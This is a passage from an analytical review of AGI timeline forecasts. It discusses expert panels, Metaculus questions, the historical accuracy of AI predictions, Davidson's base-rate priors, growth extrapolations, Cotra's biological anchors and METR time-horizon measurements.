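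Those growth forecasts are modest for a world that has had such machines for twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense involves growth of about 19% a year. The forecasts cover only a single year, so they don't rule out a burst of faster growth earlier, and AI could improve enormously without the economy growing as fast. Still, the typical LEAP expert does not seem to think that human-level AI leads to explosive economic growth.

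### When the panel decides the outcome

A scored question needs a rule for settling it, and strict rules are easy to apply but can exclude events that seem to be what the question was about. LEAP's ninth wave included a question about when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released both models.

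No strict rule of this kind exists for AGI, so LEAP asks forecasters to predict what its own panellists will say. The institute can eventually score these forecasts, but each one mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it has arrived, and a 10% chance of wrongly announcing it if it has not. Her answer should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, which is six points above her estimate for AGI itself because she thinks the panel could be wrong.

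In November 2025, two outside readers noticed a worse problem with an early LEAP question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it was a predicted share of votes, which isn't the same as a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

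Two people with very different views could both have answered 20%, and the data don't show which view a respondent held. One is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The other sees a 20% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that every panellist would choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that nobody would. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the second person's best answer is the probability-weighted average of 100% and 0%, which is 20%. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question as asking for a probability, and others probably did too.

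The institute corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also accepted a separate criticism, that "best match" among three options is a weaker claim than "this will happen". The slow scenario was already fairly ambitious, with AI doing about half of all day-long freelance software jobs, and respondents could not choose less progress than that. The institute defended the method, saying that researchers can score it and that it separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the group will conclude. It added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, but many readers wanted this number more than any other in the report, and the correction cannot show what respondents meant.

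The AGI question of 2026 is better because it asks for an actual probability, the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer still depends on how the panel will judge, and the panel's membership and standards could change considerably before 2050.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public platform where volunteers forecast thousands of events. Forecasts from two of its questions are widely quoted as dates for AGI, and both questions use a list of tests, instead of a vote, to decide whether AGI has arrived.

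The easier question is when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The harder question is when someone will announce the first "general" AI, which must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, score highly on programming problems and on exam questions from many subjects, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

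In 2020 the median for general AI, the harder question, was about fifty years away, and by the end of 2024 it was around 2031. Since then it has moved in both directions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a self-published review from February, gives medians of February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed the first median six months later, at August 2028, and the second nine months earlier, at October 2032. The expected wait for weakly general AI therefore stayed at about two years.

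The criteria may be one reason. One system must pass all the tests, and somebody has to run them. AI companies gain little from proving that their newest model can play a video game from 1984, so a system could be able to pass long before anyone announces it. The requirements also make the two questions poor substitutes for LEAP's. Passing every test on the harder list wouldn't guarantee that a system could replace an accountant, and a system that replaced every accountant might still fail to build the car. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 18-year gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts is real disagreement. Metaculus forecasters also choose their own questions, and those who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast it.

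### How past forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the longest-running test of such forecasts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute paid superforecasters and subject experts for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity, and 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were clearly more accurate than a group of educated members of the public. But both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

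The errors on AI were large. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

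More recent forecasts of AI's results on ability tests were more accurate. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared their median forecasts with the results. The table adds LEAP's forecasts for 2026.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
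|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too low |
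| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Much too high |
| LEAP experts: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Much too low |
| LEAP experts: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

AI Digest recruited its respondents mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Even so, their forecasts were roughly right on most of the tests and far too low on revenue. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, the growth rates many respondents assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion.

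The two overestimates had different causes. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly because companies train their models for that test. Their forecast of 88% was higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the many models Epoch had run could solve. On public opinion, some expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within the year, which did not happen.

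Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration overall, but only 58% did for revenue. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks of the panel closing on 20 December 2025. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, according to a reader's comment under the institute's article, the test had 15 problems, so the model reached 33% by solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them.

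The software-task forecast uses METR's time horizon. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a test of an Anthropic model raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as already within the range of the median forecasts. But it passed only the public's forecast of 3 hours, and fell just short of the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5, with more than seven months left in the year.

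A third LEAP forecast concerned when AI would beat human forecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had announced that AI had probably matched the group. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters. The announcement doesn't settle when AI will beat the group, but the later dates look too late.

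Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives reasons not to read too much into this. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment, and so many AI systems are entered that one may win by luck. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but LEAP's panellists raised the same doubts.

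In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. "Slightly" understates the error, since 18 months is three times the forecast. A one-year error matters little for a six-month forecast, but if the same ratio applied to a five-year forecast of AGI, AGI could take 15 years.

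### Does skill on short questions carry over to AGI?

There is good evidence that some people forecast better than others, even for events most of a year away. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Crowds also forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions from four platforms, over periods from hours to years, crowd probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

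People who have learned to avoid overconfidence and notice when a question has a catch probably keep those habits when forecasting AGI. The tournament partly supports this, since both trained forecasters and experts beat the public over three years. No comparable group has a better record on long-range questions, so it would be odd to ignore them.

One argument against relying on superforecasters is that their AI estimates in the same tournament were further off than the experts'. They earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change usually works. Doing the same for AI, where change was fast, could explain their larger errors. They may have adapted since, as by 2026 their forecast dates for both AGI and AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks were earlier than the experts'.

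AI forecasters show that skill can fail to transfer even between similar kinds of question. They now perform about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals from Metaculus beat the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People may not share this weakness, but LEAP's AGI date is itself conditional and lies decades beyond anything on which humans or machines have been scored.

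A more basic difficulty is that short-run questions test only part of an AGI forecast. A forecaster needs to know how fast test scores will rise and how much will be left to do once they are high. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the 2025 test scores about equally well, with the later group ahead by a margin well within chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important disagreement between them is whether high scores mean that AGI is near.

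Even a perfect record on one-year questions would not tell us how to correct LEAP's long-range forecasts if a nearer one proved wrong. Its experts' median forecasts are 2030 for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century. If AI reached the eight-hour mark in 2027 instead, the AGI forecast could be corrected in two ways. If the experts were still right about the time between that milestone and AGI, AGI would arrive three years earlier, in 2047. If they had overestimated the whole path in the same proportion, the wait from 2026 would be a quarter as long as they expected, six years instead of 24, and AGI would arrive in 2032.

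## Evidence from history and base rates

Surveys and panels record what people believe now. The historical record is a check that depends less on those beliefs. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and researchers have spent decades on many other hard problems, so we can look at how such predictions and efforts usually turned out.

### Past predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The predictions went back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the year by which the predictor gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, if they stated one, and the midpoint if they gave a range.

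Many people had predicted human-level AI in about twenty years. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. A date twenty years away is also convenient for predictors, because it makes their work seem important but can't be proved wrong for most of a career.

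They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The paper apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on another basis, such as a model or an argument. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictors' field. The last column of the table comes from a cleaned version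 of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 (13 predictions) |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 (16 predictions) |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 (6 predictions) |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 (6 predictions) |

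AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, though the samples are tiny. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. We can't tell which from these data.

AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person and statements that weren't about general AI. The remaining predictions are mostly public statements, which people are more likely to make when they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias moves the median by less than ten years.

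The argument from failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because predictions of short waits fail first. Suppose that forecasters in 1980 divided evenly between waits of 10, 30 and 50 years. By 2012 the first two groups would have been proved wrong, so the failed predictions would have an average wait of 20 years, against 30 for the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that if failed predictions look just like the full set, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones. Comparing earlier and later predictions directly is more useful. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar waiting times, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

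AI researchers have not always said that human-level AI is about twenty years away, so we can't dismiss their recent forecasts as mere habit. Their median forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. LEAP's experts gave a median close to the 2024 one in 2026, expecting AGI in 24 years if it comes this century.

Also, until a technology arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have been wrong. Someone who reviewed forecasts of powered flight in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew, would have found only failures. The record shows that individual predictions contain little information, which is a reason to widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala similarly concluded that any predicted date deserves far more uncertainty.

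### How much hype there was

A related argument is that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, so we should discount the early dates predicted today. Muehlhauser (2016) tested this for Open Philanthropy by reading several histories of AI and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

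Other well-known examples are less clear. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article's other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", make his denial believable.

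A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later, so the typical researcher near the peak of the hype expected to wait about half a century.

Muehlhauser adds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow commercial problems. The history therefore contains one wave of excessive optimism about human-level AI rather than a regular cycle, which is too little to calculate a discount from. The collected predictions also provide few independent cases, because about 70% of them come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one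 interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

### What seventy years without success imply

The time already spent trying to build human-level AI is also evidence about when it will arrive. AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and human-level AI has been one of its aims ever since. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers when we should expect AGI if we know only how much effort has gone into AI, that it hasn't yet produced AGI, and how long comparable projects have taken. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is a probability assigned before considering more detailed evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because they use a little general knowledge but nothing about how today's AI works.

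He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events whose probability is unknown. The rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real results, then estimates the chance of success on the next trial as total successes divided by total trials. After n failures and no successes, that estimate is 1/(n + 2).

Applied to AI with one trial a year, this gives absurd results. Before the first trial the chance is 1/2, so an observer in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 1/2 with a lower first-trial chance, f. The chance of success on the next trial, after n failures, becomes:

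1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/300 is like imagining 300 earlier trials of which one succeeded. It also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years of research.

Count 1957 as the first trial and suppose that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Then n is 70. With f at 1/300, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%. Each further failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so the chance of failing in all ten years up to the end of 2036 is:

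369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is what remains, 10/379 or 2.6%. With f at 1/100 it is 10/179, or 5.6%.

The same formula gave Davidson 4.2% in 2021. The figure has fallen to 2.6% almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen, since the chance for a single year has hardly changed (1/364 then and 1/370 now). The formula counts each of the six years since 2021 as a failure, the same as any year in the 1970s, even though ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra appeared in that time.

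A lot depends on f. Davidson estimates it from four comparison classes and considers all four arguments fairly weak. The right-hand column shows the result of the formula above for each value of f.

| Comparison class | Davidson's reasoning | Value of f | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but failures are missing from the list | 1/50 (optimistic) | 7.8% |
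| | | 1/300 (conservative) | 2.6% |
| | | 1/3000 (lower bound) | 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If f were higher, the method would predict too many revolutions at once | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two have ever done so | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | 1/170 | 4.0% |

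Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. He considers the first class the most informative and the mathematical class the least informative, although the mathematical class has the best data.

For every value of f in his preferred range, the long wait lowers the yearly chance of AGI only modestly. With f at 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce it from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who gives AGI well under a 1% chance by 2036 must therefore think that it looked likely to take many centuries even before anyone had tried to build it, because the decades of failure don't justify so low a probability.

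### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tries other definitions of a trial. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years researchers have ever spent on AI counts as a trial. He sets f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same answer as before. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and at that rate a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field.

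Counting each year in the earlier example as 2.5 trials turns the 70 years of failure into 175 trials and the next ten years into 25. This raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to about 5%. The extra past failures lower the chance, but with f at 1/300 the extra future trials raise it by more. Davidson's own figure for 2036, calculated from 2020, rises from 4% to 8%.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson assumes that computing power became 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from $1 to $4.6 million. For 2036 he considers spending of $100 million and of $100 billion. In his central case, each doubling of computing power is equivalent to a little over three ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and 13%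 with the higher. The lower assumption is already out of date, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

The starting date matters more here. If AI needs roughly as much computing power as a brain, then we can learn little from failures before such power was affordable. Davidson puts that point at about 2000. Ignoring the earlier failures raises the estimated chance, and giving this possibility half the weight brings his central estimate for the computing version to 15%.

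For his overall estimate, he weights the three versions equally and assigns a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. He then gives less weight to versions that made AGI likely before 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates for the same dates are 1% and 5%, and his high estimates are 18% and 35%.

Rapid growth in effort therefore brings AGI forward more than it raises the chance of ever reaching it. Counting only calendar years, with f at 1/300, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and 18% by 2100. The full mixture doubles the 2036 figure but hardly changes the 2100 one, partly because it includes some chance that AGI is impossible.

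### Sudden jumps in past technologies

History can also inform estimates of takeoff speed. If technologies often leap far ahead of their earlier trend, AI might go from below human level to far above it in one step, even without AI speeding up AI research. AI Impacts looked for such leaps in a study completed in 2020, measuring each leap in years of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress on some measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, increasing the energy released per kilogram of explosive by thousands of years' worth of earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* brought a similar jump in the size of ships, and a ceramic discovered in 1987 brought one in the temperature at which materials can superconduct.

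These examples show that very large jumps can happen, so we can't rule out a sudden takeoff by arguing that technology always advances smoothly, but they don't show how likely one is. AI Impacts looked at many of the trends because someone had suspected a jump, so ten out of forty would be much too high a rate for technologies in general. Several of the jumps also came from a decision to build something enormous, rather than from a discovery that made further progress easier.

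Measuring jumps in years also makes slow and fast trends hard to compare. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a century of progress is an improvement of about 10%. If it doubles every year, ten years of progress is a thousandfold improvement. AI performance already rises quickly on many measures, so a jump of a given number of years would be much larger in absolute terms than most of those in the study, and probably rarer. But AI could surprise people without jumping ahead of its trend, because a steep enough trend could take it from below the human range to above it within a few years.

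### Economic growth over thousands of years

Another historical argument extrapolates the growth of the world economy. For most of history the economy took many centuries to double. It grew faster after farming spread, and after the industrial revolution it doubled within decades. David Roodman, who worked with Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to this record and extended it into the future. According to Karnofsky, Roodman's projection implies explosive growth, or more than 30% a year, sometime between 2043 and 2065.

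A simplified version shows how a long, slow history can lead to such a result. Let Y be the size of the economy, and suppose its growth rate is a × Yᵇ, where a and b are positive constants, so that a larger economy grows faster. If b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14, then 10, then 7, and infinitely many doublings would take about 68 years in total. No real economy can double infinitely often, so the equation must eventually break down, but the argument is that growth could become very fast before that happens.

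The usual explanation for the past acceleration is a feedback loop. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. AI could restart the loop, because an economy could build new workers without waiting for children to grow up.

Economists have raised several objections to Roodman's curve. Estimates of output in ancient times are largely guesses, and the curve's fit depends on them. The feedback loop between output and population has also broken, since people in rich countries now have fewer children. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for well over a century, even though the number of researchers has multiplied, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. That 2% is also a base rate, and it comes from much better data than Roodman's curve.

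Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. Suppose that machines take over 90% of the work in making every product, and people must still do the remaining 10%. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the economy can make at most ten times as much as before. Over 20 years, that would be growth of about 12% a year, far above anything a rich country has achieved but well short of explosive. This objection is strong for AI that does most cognitive work, but much weaker for HLMI in the "every task" sense, since no work would then depend on people. Land, energy and the time experiments take could still limit growth.

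Davidson wrote a separate report on these questions, which economists reviewed. Karnofsky quotes its conclusion that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible economic view, sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. The growth record shows that growth need not stay at the last century's 2%, but not when it might accelerate.

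Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more sceptical. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but only a 3.8% chance that world output in any year by then would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Even if only AGI could cause such growth, the two forecasts together imply at most about a 29% chance that AGI, once achieved, would do so by 2070.

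The economist Robin Hanson instead divides the same history into periods of steady growth (foraging, farming and industry) with abrupt changes between them, and estimates when the next change is due from the number of times the economy doubled in each period. Epoch AI describes a model based on this idea that gives transformative AI an 8% chance by 2050 and 21% by 2100. Armstrong and Sotala test such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the pattern would survive. If the industrial revolution depended on accidents of European religion, for example, the spacing of Hanson's periods is a coincidence. They found that his model conflicts with many plausible views of history. The pattern could also easily be an accident because it is based on only three periods and two changes.

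### Which comparison to choose, and how much it should count

Critics of base rates say that the answer depends on the comparison class and that there is no neutral way to choose one. Davidson's numbers support this criticism. In the table above, estimates from the first class alone range from 0.3% to 7.8% for the next ten years.

The choice of starting date causes the same problem. People have always wanted to automate their work, so someone could start the count in 5000 BC. With f at 1/100, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 0.2%, compared with 9% for a 1956 start and 12% for a 2000 start. Davidson reasonably replies that a year in the Bronze Age contained very little technological progress. If each year counts in proportion to its progress, all the years before 1956 add up to about 140 modern ones, which raises the chance to 5%. Some choices of comparison class are therefore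 bad, and arguing about them narrows the range, but the remaining values still differ several-fold.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, goes further and argues that AI research has no clear "first trial", so f has no meaning and the whole method is useless. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of lottery draws. He tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early decades but agreed with the simple formula to within a factor of about two after fifty years. The exact form of the model therefore matters less than the reader suggests, but this doesn't help with choosing f.

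Davidson himself acknowledges a more serious weakness, that the method ignores all evidence about how close AI is to human level. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of the time were so far from AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low. Many AI forecasters had already moved away from base rates by then. When Epoch AI reviewed timeline models with data from 2022, its staff gave Davidson's model an average weight of 0.28 and a model based on the brain's computing power 0.50. Individual weights for Davidson's model ranged at least from 0.08 to 0.50. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, moved its forecasts to earlier dates at about that time, largely because it relied less on base rates than before.

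Base rates should count for less as better evidence appears. To update the probability of AGI by 2036, Bayes' rule converts it to odds and multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if AGI were coming by then than if it weren't. A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. If the AI progress of the last few years is ten times more likely in a world where AGI comes by 2036, the odds become 10 to 37, a probability of 21%. Starting from 5.6%, the same evidence gives 37%. If the evidence is a hundred times more likely, the two results are 73% and 86%. The starting point matters much less when the evidence is very strong than when it is moderately strong.

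The founders of AI had direct evidence of progress in programs that proved theorems and played games. As Muehlhauser recounts, some founders believed that great chess would require the core of human intelligence, so progress at chess looked like progress towards everything else. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Today's systems are much more general, which makes the same mistake less likely, but a forecaster who takes high test scores as proof that AGI is near is making a similar assumption.

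Forecasters can also trust base rates too much. Davidson's rate for mathematical conjectures comes from a period when mathematicians worked without today's AI systems, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly they will settle conjectures with such help. Base rates are least reliable when something new enters the process, and people who expect AGI soon say this has happened.

Davidson's versions based on researchers and computing power already include the growth in effort, so a forecaster who starts from his 8% and raises it because computing power is growing quickly counts that growth twice. The yearly version, which gives 2.6% to 5.6% by 2036, is a safer starting point for someone who plans to add a projection from computing power.

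## Projections from computing power and measured AI performance

Base rates don't account for how close current AI is to human level. Forecasters have tried to account for this in two main ways. One is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and work out when a developer could afford it. The other is to measure the difficulty of the tasks AI can already do and extend the trend. The first method was the most influential in 2020, but many of the best-known forecasts from 2026 rely on the second.

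### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she drew on biology, which had already produced general intelligence. According to Epoch AI, one of her "anchors" for the estimate is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution took to produce the human brain. Others start from the size of the brain or the genome, and vary how much thinking an AI model must do at each step of its training.

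Across the anchors, the requirement ranged from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁵² arithmetic operations. Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution over the requirement. She then projected how much computation a developer could buy in each future year, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the required computation by then.

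Because the supply of computation grows exponentially, a range of 28 factors of ten in the computation required corresponds to a range of decades in the date. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Cotra's, that each year a dollar buys 1.25 times as much computation, spending on the largest training run doubles, and better algorithms halve the computation needed. Together these changes raise the effective supply fivefold a year. A tenfold error in the requirement then moves the date by 1.4 years, and the whole range covers 40 years. If spending stopped growing, the effective supply would rise by 2.5 times a year and the range would cover 70 years.

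Cotra's model gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Both forecasts use the same model and its comparisons with biology, so 2052 and 2040 are not independent pieces of evidence.

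The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers work too differently for us to infer much about the computation one needs from the computation the other needs. The wide range of anchors partly addresses this objection by allowing for large errors. But the wider the range, the more the median depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment. Computation may also not be enough, because a developer needs suitable data and a training method that works, and either might not be ready when the chips are.

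The forecast is also hard to test. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 above 10²⁵ operations, so the forecast's lowest estimates of the computing required were too low, but most of its range has not been ruled out. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes, as people do with climate models.

### How METR measures time horizons

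Measuring what AI can do avoids the comparison with brains. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a measure. METR now maintains the measurements and explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, although for some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

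METR fits a curve to each system's results. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and p is 80% for tasks of about 70 minutes, so k is about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 60% chance at a six-hour task and a 40% chance at a 24-hour one.

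Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values that METR's data file contained on 6 October 2026.

| System | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
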